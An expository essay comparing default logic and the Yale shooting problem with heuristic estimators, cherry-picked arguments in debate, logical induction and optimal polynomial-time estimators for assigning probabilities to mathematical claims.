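In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, computer scientists at Yale, published a small problem that defeated the existing formalisms. A man is alive and a gun is loaded. Someone waits for a moment and then shoots at the man. Three default rules express the presumption that things stay as they are:

1. If the man is alive before the wait, he is alive after it.
2. If the gun is loaded before the wait, it is loaded after it.
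3. If the man is alive after the wait, he is alive after the shot.

There is also a strict rule that if the man is alive and the gun is loaded when the shot comes, he is dead afterwards. Anyone would conclude that he survives the wait and dies from the shot. But the strict rule implies only that the three defaults cannot all hold, and an exception to any one of them is enough to restore consistency:

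| Exception | During the wait | After the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 | Nothing changes | The man is dead |
| Rule 2 | The gun somehow becomes unloaded | The man is alive |
| Rule 1 | The man dies for no reason | The man is dead |

McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes no more exceptions than the facts require. Each story needs just one exception, so the method gives no grounds for preferring the first. Reiter's logic excludes the third story because nothing prevents us from applying rule 1. But it still has an extension in which the gun unloads itself and the man survives, so a skeptical reasoner cannot conclude that the shot kills him.

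The usual fix is to add information about causes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach observed that once we know an event's immediate causes, we can learn nothing more about it from other facts, except those about its effects. The gun's state after the wait depends only on its state before, so we should work out what happens during the wait before applying the rule about shooting. This gives the intended answer. Similarly, Terence Tao's rule for correlated events is to presume that they are independent given their cause. In 1995, Fangzhen Lin went further by presuming that facts are causally unrelated unless we have reason to think otherwise.

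### High probabilities and maximum entropy

By 1975, Ernest Adams had proposed a probabilistic reading of such rules, in which "birds normally fly" means that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is very close to 1. A conclusion follows if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the rules' probabilities close enough to 1. Adams's logic satisfies the same conditions as the logic of Kraus and colleagues. It allows few conclusions, because each must hold under every probability distribution that satisfies the rules. We cannot even infer that a red bird flies, since red birds might be the exceptions.

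Of all the distributions that satisfy the rules, the maximum-entropy version uses only the one with the largest entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, which is the most evenly spread. Suppose we know only that 90% of Swedes are tall and 90% are fair-haired. The maximum-entropy distribution treats the two traits as independent, so here it agrees with the presumption of independence. If we instead know only that 90% are both tall and fair-haired, it divides the other 10% equally among the three remaining combinations.

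| What we know | Tall and fair | Tall, not fair | Short and fair | Short, not fair | Share of short Swedes who are fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% tall, 90% fair | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 90% both | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 50% |

The first row solves the drowning problem, since we still expect Jon to be fair even though he is unusually short for a Swede. The second row shows a drawback of this solution. As default rules, "Swedes are normally tall" and "Swedes are normally fair" are together equivalent to "Swedes are normally both", although the statements differ when read as percentages. Yet as the exceptions become rarer, the probability that a short Swede is fair approaches 1 under the separate rules and stays at 1/2 under the combined one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that every attempt to solve the drowning problem has this kind of drawback, and that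 a growing number of researchers think nobody should try to solve it. For example, if Tweety is a bird that does not fly, we should hesitate to conclude that Tweety has strong wing muscles, because weak muscles might be the reason.

Maximum entropy could also fill a gap in the presumption of independence by estimating how often three gates of a circuit all output 1 when we know only how each pair behaves. But these estimates are hard to compute. Averages under a single consistent distribution are linear, respect any proofs used to constrain the distribution, and stay between 0 and 1. Neyman's result shows that no fast estimator can have all three properties unless P = PP.

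### How heuristic estimators differ

A default rule lets us accept a conclusion outright and then use it as a premise. Given the default that birds fly, and 100 birds with no known exceptions, we can conclude in Reiter's logic that all of them fly. If each bird independently has a 99% chance of flying, the probability that all 100 fly is only 37%. An estimator can return that figure, but we cannot reuse its estimates as facts. For example, it may estimate an unknown digit as 4.5, which is not a possible value.

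Putting numbers on an argument does not by itself make it more reliable. Rushby finds no generally accepted way to combine logic with probability. He cites Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and got implausible results from all 12 by altering the inventors' examples.

Default logic also needs a separate rule for each subject, such as birds or Quakers. Christiano and colleagues want to avoid "a very long list of 'heuristic axioms'" and to derive models like Cramér's from simpler principles. This is more likely to work in mathematics than with birds, because the definition of a prime determines how many twin primes there are. A rule has to state that most birds fly, since this can't be deduced from a definition of "bird".

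Presuming independence is also different from believing that independence is likely. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) discusses the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately, who held that a presumption stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, and insisted that it is not a "preponderance of probability". The presumption of independence is of this kind, since two quantities in a large calculation are rarely exactly uncorrelated.

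The two approaches also differ in what can block a default. Reiter's rule does not apply if its conclusion contradicts anything that follows from our beliefs, even if nobody has noticed the contradiction. Checking this can be impossible, because no program can decide in general whether a set of statements in first-order logic is consistent. An estimator avoids this problem because someone else has to search for contrary arguments.

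When arguments conflict, default logic and Dung's frameworks select which ones to accept, whereas an estimator should combine them. For Nixon, suppose that 20% of all people are pacifists, along with 80% of Quakers and 10% of Republicans. The odds of pacifism are then 1 to 4, 4 to 1 and 1 to 9. If being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent among pacifists, and also among everyone else, the odds for someone who is both are

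$$\frac{4 \times \tfrac{1}{9}}{\tfrac{1}{4}} = \frac{16}{9},$$

which is a probability of 64%. A skeptic would have had no opinion.

Choosing between arguments can go wrong when one refines another. In the three-input circuit, a second argument, about a shared input, undercut the original estimate of 30/64, and a third undercut the second and gave the correct 16/64. If we enter these as a chain of attacks, the grounded extension contains the third argument and the original one, just as it contained C and A in the library example. This reinstates 30/64, even though the circuit still has the shared input. We could avoid this by entering the fact about the shared input as a separate argument, but that would already involve much of the work of combining the arguments.

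Combining two corrections to an estimate can make it worse. Christiano and colleagues estimated the total weight of all round trips through a network that visit every point once. They corrected one estimate using the links leaving each point and another using the links entering each point, and the two estimates could differ even in sign. Merging them as if the corrections were independent often gave a better estimate than either. But when a few links had most of the weight, the merged estimate could be much worse than one with neither correction, because drawing the same link twice repeats both its starting point and its endpoint. Accounting for this dependence typically gave a much better estimate than either correction alone.

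### Good defaults and bad conclusions

The Yale problem remains if we replace the default rules with probabilities. If we give each of the three rules an independent 1% chance of an exception, then condition on the fact that they cannot all hold, each of the three stories has a probability of about one third. If we work forward in time, with a 1% chance that the gun becomes unloaded and a 1% chance that the man dies during the wait, the intended story has a probability of 98%. Both calculations presume independence, but between different events, and the presumption does not determine which events to choose.

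Mathematical estimates have the same weakness. Cramér's random model of the primes can support a false claim if we add freely chosen facts about the primes to it, which Christiano and colleagues warned against doing. For example, the model gives a probability of $1/\ln 91$, or 22%, to the false claim that 91 is prime. It gives a probability of roughly $10^{-22}$ to the exact list of the 21 primes between 100 and 200. Because that list is correct, we can prove the statement "either 91 is prime or this list is correct". But nearly all random sets that satisfy this statement contain 91, so adding it to the model raises the probability that 91 is prime from 22% to almost 100%. We can refute this result by factoring 91 into 7 × 13, but we would have no such refutation for a claim that nobody can settle.

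In both cases, every step looks acceptable by itself, and the formalism has no rule that admits the useful steps and excludes the harmful ones. The core difficulty is the same, but some details differ. A circuit's definition specifies which gates feed which, so it already contains the ordering that researchers had to add to the Yale problem, though facts about the primes have no such ordering. A conflict between default rules usually shows up as several extensions, whereas an estimator returns a single number that may look reasonable.

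Estimators have a better standard of success than Pollock's theory or default logic, because the quantity being estimated has a true value, which a computer can calculate in small cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock's theory rests only on intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the objection to default logic. For example, researchers recognized the Yale result as a failure because it contradicted common knowledge about loaded guns.

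## When more arguments make an estimate worse

An estimated quantity has a true value, so we can check whether a new argument brings the estimate closer to it. New arguments often do, but Christiano and colleagues expect that even an ideal estimator will sometimes become less accurate when given one, and therefore don't include steady improvement among their six properties.

### Chance and undiscovered structure

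An estimate can be wrong by chance, or because of structure that nobody has noticed. The probabilities that an estimator returns cover only chance.

There are four twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and we can calculate how likely chance is to produce at least that many. If pairs occur independently, their count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. The uncorrected density gives an average of 1.2 pairs and a 3% probability of four or more. Correcting for small primes raises the average to 1.6 and the probability to 7%, so how much we can attribute to chance depends on how much structure we have found.

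The estimator makes no allowance for undiscovered structure, which is how it could assign a probability of 1 to the false conclusion about consecutive primes. Christiano and colleagues accept this and do not require an estimator to be calibrated, so the statements it rates at 90% need not be true nine times in ten.

A failure of independence does not always point to structure. Checking Fermat's equation for $n = 4$ and $a = 6$ shows that it has no solution, so two events treated as independent in the estimate never happen together. But the estimate had already given this outcome a probability of 99.5%, so it needs no special explanation. The identity for cubes, by contrast, did reveal structure.

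### A correct proof that misleads

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be 1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value. The estimate of $A + B + C$ is then 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises it to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on $B$ and $C$:

| $B$ and $C$ | True sum | Error before the proof | Error after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One of each (two ways) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
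| Both −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof helps in three of the four equally likely cases, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. In the fourth case, the proof is still correct but happens to make the estimate worse.

Someone who knows all three values can deliberately mislead in six of the eight combinations, those where the three values are not all equal. In these cases, one value has the opposite sign from the total. Proving only that value moves the estimate from 0 to a value with the wrong sign and doubles the error from 1 to 2.

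### Cherry-picked terms

The longer a sum is, the further someone can skew an estimate of it by choosing which terms to submit. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider sums whose terms look random, where the only way to learn a term is to compute it. Suppose there are 1,000 terms, each 1 or −1, and the true total is 32, a typical result of chance. Then 516 terms are 1 and 484 are −1. Someone who submits only the negative terms moves the estimate from 0 to −484, although every submitted value is correct.

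With a finite sum, the estimate becomes exact once all the terms are in. An infinite series may never get that far. Let each $f(x)$ be 1 or −1 at random, and let

$$X = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(x)}{x^{2/3}}.$$

The variance of $X$ is the sum of $1/x^{4/3}$, or about 3.6, so $X$ is finite with probability 1 and typically within about 2 of zero. But the positive terms add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. If the estimator receives only the positive terms among the first 300,000, its estimate rises to about 100. More positive terms would raise it further, and enough negative terms would bring it below zero. Adding the terms in order would bring the estimate to $X$, but the estimator can use only the terms it is given.

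One might hope to fix this by hearing both sides. Two debaters could take turns, one submitting arguments that raise the estimate and the other arguments that lower it. In the series above, their efforts would roughly cancel. Christiano and colleagues therefore change the terms so that $f(x)$ is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. The average is still 0, and $X$ is still finite with probability 1. The $k$th positive term now comes at about position $3k$, and the $k$th negative term at about $1.5k$. If each debater always submits the largest term left, round $k$ changes the estimate by

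$$\frac{2}{(3k)^{2/3}} - \frac{1}{(1.5k)^{2/3}} \approx \frac{0.2}{k^{2/3}}.$$

These changes add up without limit. After a million rounds the estimate is about 59, although $X$ is typically within 3 of zero. The debater arguing for a high value wins because positive terms are rarer but larger, so each argument on that side changes the estimate more.

These series have no provable upper or lower bound, and adding bounds might help. To test this, Christiano and colleagues return to terms of 1 and −1, cut off the running total at −1 and 1, and redefine $X$ as the highest level to which the cut-off total keeps returning. This $X$ provably lies between −1 and 1, even if nobody can prove that the series converges.

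Suppose the submitted terms add up to −100. The remaining terms would have to add up to more than 99 to lift the total above −1, and the standard deviation of their sum is less than 2, so a reasonable estimate is almost exactly −1. An opponent can then submit positive terms until the total is 100, which makes a reasonable estimate almost exactly 1. The first swing uses the negative terms among about the first 300,000, the second uses the positive terms among the first 2.4 million, and the third uses the negative terms among the first 8 million. There are always enough terms for another swing. With a suitable mixture of this example and the lopsided one, the estimate would swing back and forth forever even in a debate with strict turns.

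### Conditioning on a chosen fact

Adding a chosen fact to a random model of the primes, which made 91 look prime, is a quicker kind of cherry-picking. Christiano and colleagues warned that it works for any claim.

To support a claim $C$, we choose a true fact $F$ that is extremely improbable in the model. Since $F$ is true, so is "$C$ or $F$", and conditioning on that statement gives

$$P(C \mid C \text{ or } F) \;\geq\; \frac{P(C)}{P(C) + P(F)}.$$

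If $P(F)$ is tiny compared with $P(C)$, the result is close to 1. For 91, $F$ was the exact list of primes between 100 and 200, which has a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

An opponent can use the same trick to argue that 91 is not prime. Let $F'$ be the exact list of primes between 100 and 300, which has a probability of about $10^{-41}$ in Cramér's model. The opponent proves "91 is not prime or $F'$". Given both statements, the random set must match the long list if 91 is prime, and the short list if it is not. The long list is far less likely to match, so the probability that 91 is prime drops to about $10^{-20}$. A list of the primes up to 400 would reverse the result again. Whoever writes out the longest list wins, even though the lists are irrelevant to whether 91 is prime.

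### How far the problem reaches

A reasoner who knew how the arguments were selected could correct for the selection. If an advocate submits the strongest available argument for a high value, the lack of a stronger one is also evidence. A heuristic estimator cannot make this correction because it receives the arguments without any information about where they came from. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard its output as a reasonable belief only when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

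Their test of success is stricter, since it requires some estimates to hold up against misleading arguments. They think this is still possible because the problem seems to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities, which they suspect a condition like absolute convergence would rule out. A series converges absolutely if its sum stays finite when we make every term positive. For example, if we divide $f(x)$ by $x^2$ in the first series, the positive terms add up to less than 1.65, so no selection can push the estimate above that. They do not know how to define such a condition for quantities in general and are disappointed that a provable bound is not enough. They write that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking could prevent convergence for arbitrary quantities, their goal would be impossible and the entire project would be in question.

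Cherry-picking can distort estimates of even well-behaved quantities if the arguments cover a large share of the cases. For example, someone could list all 8,169 twin prime pairs below one million and submit nothing about the other numbers. The estimator would still add the number of pairs it expects among those other numbers, so its estimate would nearly double, from 8,248 to about 16,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest the count below $2^{256}$ as a test case. That count is about $5 \times 10^{72}$, so no list anyone could write would noticeably change the estimate. Their optimism is more plausible for quantities like this, which have far more parts than any set of arguments could cover.

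### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This principle concerns how the estimator uses the arguments it receives. The three-term sum fits the principle because, before anyone proves the value of $A$, the proof is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, even though the proof may turn out to be misleading.

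The simpler of their two formal versions is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ taken from it,

$$G\bigl(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

An estimator that has only the smaller set of arguments should use its current estimate as its best guess of what the estimate would be with the larger set, as in the example of the twenty digits. The expression it is estimating contains the extra arguments, but the estimator should not use them until it receives them.

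Iterated estimation still allows some bad estimators. Suppose a proof of $A$ moves an estimator's value for $A + B + C$ only halfway, from 0 to $A/2$. Before the proof, the estimator also estimates $A/2$ as 0, so it satisfies the rule even though it clearly underuses the proof.

The other version, error orthogonality, excludes this. For any quantities $X$ and $Y$, and any sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ taken from $\Pi$, it requires

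$$G\Bigl(\bigl(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)\bigr) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\Big|\, \Pi_2\Bigr) = 0.$$

An estimate's error should be uncorrelated with any estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. The halfway estimator's error is $A/2 + B + C$. Multiplying this by its estimate, $A/2$, gives $1/4$ plus terms whose best guess is 0. Since the best guess for the product is $1/4$ rather than 0, the estimate predicts the error. Doubling the estimate to $A$ would remove the correlation, because the error would then be $B + C$, which has no predictable relation to $A$.

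Both rules involve the estimator's guesses about its own output, so an estimator could exploit a loophole by treating such questions as a special case. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether also requiring linearity and respect for proofs would close this loophole. The rules are also little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code. They do not specify the right output for any simple input.

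### Averaging over a family of problems

To avoid these difficulties, Christiano and colleagues replace the outer $G$ with an ordinary average over a random family of problems. They call an estimator accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if its error has no correlation with $X$ across the family:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\bigl[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\bigr] = 0.$$

For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate $3c_2$ has error $2c_1$, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the error is correlated with $c_1$, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to $c_1$. Adding $2c_1$ makes the estimate exact.

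Linear regression can merge several estimates accurately by finding the weights that minimize the average squared error. To find those weights, one has to know how the estimates are correlated, and this can be intractable even in simple problems. One such problem is the average product of $n$ correlated normal variables with mean zero. It is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. For four variables, with $\Sigma_{ij}$ as the covariance of variables $i$ and $j$, it is

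$$\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}.$$

With twenty variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms, one for each way to pair them all up. An argument might compute only the terms for a convenient set of pairings. If two arguments have no pairings in common, we should add their results, and if they cover the same pairings, we should count the result only once. When they share some of their pairings, the weight we give each result depends on how many they share.

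Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the pairings two sets share can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. From any formula they build two sets of pairings. One has a pairing for each way of setting the variables to true or false, and the other allows only pairings that make every clause true, so the pairings that belong to both sets correspond exactly to the solutions. Random sampling can approximate the size of the overlap, but their method may need exponentially many samples when two sets are almost identical. They conjecture that no fast method can merge such estimates exactly.

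Regression can also give worse answers than a simpler rule. Suppose that only one of the nine possible pairs of three people and three shifts is workable, so there is no workable roster. The estimates based on the people and on the shifts are both 0, and the cruder estimate based on the overall share of workable pairs is $6 \times (1/9)^3$, or about 0.008. If the weights come from tables of random normal numbers, the family that Christiano and colleagues use, regression subtracts part of the crude estimate and gives about −0.002 rosters. Multiplying the two corrections gives the correct answer, 0, but that rule fails their definition of accuracy.

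They abandoned accuracy for these reasons and had no other formal version of the principle to replace it. Cherry-picking also remained an open problem. They suggested penalizing an argument for every computation it contains, so a list of 484 selected terms would be penalized for all 484. This would favor short arguments in a search for good ones, but such a list could still mislead an estimator.

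Their main alternative was to train a statistical model of a network's activations and use it to answer questions about the network's behavior. Training would reward the model for being consistent from one layer to the next and for explaining the behavior. A simple version would fit a normal distribution to each layer, but they considered this far too crude for arbitrary behaviors. As of October 2024, they still needed a richer class of models and a training objective that would reliably produce a good explanation.

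## Logical induction and other ways to assign probabilities to mathematics

No known heuristic estimator has all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want. Other methods assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and several provably behave well, but none of them takes an argument as input.

### Why ordinary probability theory doesn't help

In probability theory, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from $1+1=2$, so we must be at least as sure of it as we are that $1+1=2$. The same holds for every theorem, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must give all theorems probability 1, including those nobody has proved yet.

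Probability theory was built for uncertainty that more thinking can't remove, such as how a hidden coin landed, but a digit of $\pi$ can be worked out by thinking alone. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules for reasoners who have not yet noticed an implication, but such proposals don't specify what the probabilities should be before anyone has proved the implication.

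The usual defense of the rules of probability is that if someone's probabilities break them, a bookmaker can offer that person a set of bets that each look fair to them but together guarantee a loss. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that avoiding all such losses is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker can do the same to anyone by knowing one theorem that they don't. Garrabrant and his co-authors weaken the standard by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time.

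### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ for each sentence $\phi$ and must buy and sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow search for proofs adds theorems to a list, which on day $n$ might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

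A trader is a program that outputs a strategy each day for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that produce the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

The orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could profit at every price from the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and selling at any other price, where it is false. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must pass through a price at which the trader does neither.

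We also need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only when a proof appeared would measure provability, not truth. If neither a sentence nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would be worthless, although exactly one of them is true. Logical induction instead values a trader's holdings in every possible world, meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not".

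Suppose the search proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but never proves either one separately. A trader has bought 10 shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and 10 of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for \$5 in total. In every remaining world, at least one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least \$10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and profit without limit.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "$1+1=2$" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day $t$, the trader never has more than $t/2$ dollars at risk, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader can exploit it.

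### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a program can compute such prices. They start with the case where the program is given a single trader's strategy for the day. They define an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost \$1 and sells only those that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The program searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the trader's gain on day $n$ below $2^{-n}$ dollars, so its total gain over all days stays below \$1.

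To handle every efficient trader at once, the program combines them into one large trading firm. It lists all possible trading programs, each with a polynomial time limit, and makes copies of each with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on. It scales down any order that could lose more than a copy's budget. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the firm, so all the copies together can lose at most

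$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If any one trader could exploit the market, its unlimited gains would outweigh these losses, and the firm would exploit the market too. But the program sets prices against the firm as if it were a single trader, which keeps the firm's total gain below \$1. No efficient trader can therefore exploit the market.

The computation is enormous because the program has to check each candidate list of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm wants to trade. For 300 sentences, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Garrabrant and his co-authors don't give a running time, since it depends on details such as the order in which the program lists the traders. They call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

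### What a logical inductor learns

The criterion has many consequences, and their proofs follow a common pattern. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could use the flaw to exploit the market.

One such theorem concerns a sequence of true statements that are easy to write down but may be very hard to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. We can still prove it for any particular input by running the program. The theorem guarantees that the price of the $n$th such statement on day $n$ approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, even if the program would take far longer than $n$ days to finish. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was too low and wait for the proof before buying another. It would profit every time and never risk more than \$1.

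Another theorem concerns statements whose truth looks random. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of $\pi$ at positions that grow so fast that nobody could compute the digits in time. Suppose 10% of these digits are 7s, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency of 7s. Then the price of "the $n$th of these digits is a 7" on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. The default argument about $\pi$ also gave 10%, but a logical inductor's price would approach 13 cents if 13% of the digits were 7s.

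Some of the other theorems match properties that heuristic estimators are supposed to have. If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices come to add up to \$1. Today's price also approaches the market's own expectation of a later price,

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr] \to 0,$$

where $f(n)$ is the later day. This closely resembles iterated estimation, which Christiano and colleagues could only propose as a rule. Neyman's proof that a fast estimator cannot be linear, respect proofs and stay between 0 and 1 is no obstacle here, because logical inductors are not fast, and on any given day their prices may be inconsistent.

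Logical induction has no equivalent of the presumption of independence. To estimate the probability that paired statements from two unpredictable sequences are both true, a logical inductor treats the combined statements as a third sequence and learns from experience how often they are true. It doesn't multiply the frequencies of the two original sequences.

All of these guarantees concern the long run. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the market still satisfies the criterion. There is also no computable deadline by which the price of each theorem must come close to \$1. If there were, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. The program would search for a proof while watching for a low price after the deadline, and one of the two searches would succeed because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below \$1.

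Even good prices can look badly calibrated. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the statements in each block share one unpredictable truth value. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement. But near the end of a block of a billion true statements, about 90% or more of the statements priced at 50 cents so far have been true. Logical inductors are provably calibrated in the long run only if the frequency of true statements converges.

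### One conjecture, two methods

Given the standard heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture, a heuristic estimator should immediately rate the conjecture as almost certain. A logical inductor cannot take the whole argument as input, because it accepts only a list of theorems. Some steps are theorems, such as the fact that every prime after 2 is odd, but the argument also relies on the presumption of independence, which is not a theorem.

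The traders, however, can use this presumption. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the number of twin prime pairs between $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ is within 10% of Hardy and Littlewood's estimate. If their conjecture is right, all but finitely many of these claims are true, and each true claim can be proved by counting. A trader that relies on the heuristic argument will buy $\phi_n$ and profit when the claim is proved. The price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ therefore approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, long before the search for proofs finds the proof by counting. For $n = 100$, that proof would take at least about $10^{30}$ characters, though we don't know whether the price is already close to \$1 by day 100.

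A trader that bought $\phi_n$ only because the earlier claims had turned out true would do just as well. The logical inductor comes to rely on the estimate because of its record, whether or not an argument supports it.

This can also be an advantage. A trader that presumed consecutive numbers are prime independently of each other would keep losing its bets on prime pairs, soon use up its budget, and stop affecting the market's prices. A heuristic estimator would keep its mistaken estimate until someone pointed out the overlooked relation.

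Confidence in every count doesn't require much confidence in the twin prime conjecture. If $\phi_n$ holds for every $n$ from 20 upward, then there are infinitely many twin primes. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a general statement should approach certainty as we check more of its cases. But no computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit, so logical inductors don't do it. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute the twin prime conjecture, its price settles strictly between \$0 and \$1.

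Before then, a related theorem may change the price. Garrabrant and his co-authors mention Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, which tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture. Their theorems don't determine how much the price should rise.

| | Logical inductor | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Theorems, as a search finds them | A quantity and a set of arguments |
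| **Source of belief** | The record of trading programs on earlier statements | The arguments, with independence presumed where they show no relation |
| **Guarantee** | Many proven properties, nearly all of them in the limit | A list of desired properties that no known estimator fully meets |
| **Cost** | Computable, but far too slow to use | Meant to be fast once someone has found the arguments |
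| **Explanatory content** | A price, with no reasons attached | The relations on which the estimate depends |

### Probabilities for all sentences at once

An older approach assigns probabilities to all sentences together and requires them to be fully consistent. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) ask what probabilities other sentences should have if we know the probabilities of some. They start from a prior, an initial distribution over all sentences, and change it as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, to fit the known probabilities.

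They want the prior to satisfy Gaifman's condition, which makes the probability that every object has some property equal to the limit of the probability that the first $n$ objects have it. They also want every sentence that could be true to have a probability above zero, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. In full generality, the two requirements conflict. For example, Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, cannot disprove the false sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from these axioms". The second requirement therefore gives this sentence a positive probability. But the axioms prove of each particular number that it does not encode such a proof, so Gaifman's condition gives the sentence a probability of zero.

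Hutter and colleagues prove that some priors satisfy Gaifman's condition and a weaker version of the other requirement. With these priors, the probability of a general statement can rise to 1 as one learns its cases, which is not always possible with logical inductors.

In arithmetic, this ability makes the prior correct but impossible for any program to compute. If we give the axioms probability 1, they settle every calculation with particular numbers, and Gaifman's condition then settles every statement about all numbers. The twin prime conjecture, for example, gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. According to Garrabrant and his co-authors, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that the distribution constructed by Hutter and his colleagues does not even have a computable approximation.

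Demski's own prior, from 2012, is easier to approximate. It draws sentences at random, favoring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process ends up keeping it. A program can approximate these probabilities, and its approximations become consistent in the limit. This alone is a weak guarantee, because the probabilities can be arbitrarily poor before proofs are found. For instance, a program can eventually get all theorems right by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 when it finds a proof.

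### The smallest average error

A third approach judges estimates by their average error over many questions. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016; a later version adds Alexander Appel as co-author) begins with the example of estimating the probability that 7614829, the number on a car's license plate, is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. Knowing that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 multiplies the chance by $2 \times \frac{3}{2} \times \frac{5}{4}$, which gives about 22%. The number is not actually prime, since it equals $271 \times 28099$.

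To define a good estimate, Kosoy considers a function $f$ and, for each size $k$, a distribution of inputs. A fast program $P$ is optimal if no other fast program $Q$ has a noticeably smaller mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] \leq \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. "Fast" again means polynomial time. For primes, an optimal program would simply give the right answer, since computers can test large numbers quickly. The 22% is a good estimate only for someone limited to mental arithmetic. But cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and that certain bits of their inputs are practically impossible to guess from the outputs. For such a bit, always answering 1/2 is optimal.

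Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimates are calibrated, and that the estimates for two events that cannot both happen add up correctly. A slightly different version of the definition also requires the error to be nearly uncorrelated with the output of every fast program. Christiano and colleagues tried an accuracy condition of the same form, but applied it only to a few chosen predictors.

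Kosoy also proves that if knowing whether one event happened gives a fast program no useful information about another, then multiplying the optimal estimates for the two events gives an optimal estimate for both happening. This requires a guarantee that no fast program could use a relation between the events, which is usually far harder to establish than what a heuristic estimator needs before it multiplies, namely that nobody has pointed out a relation.

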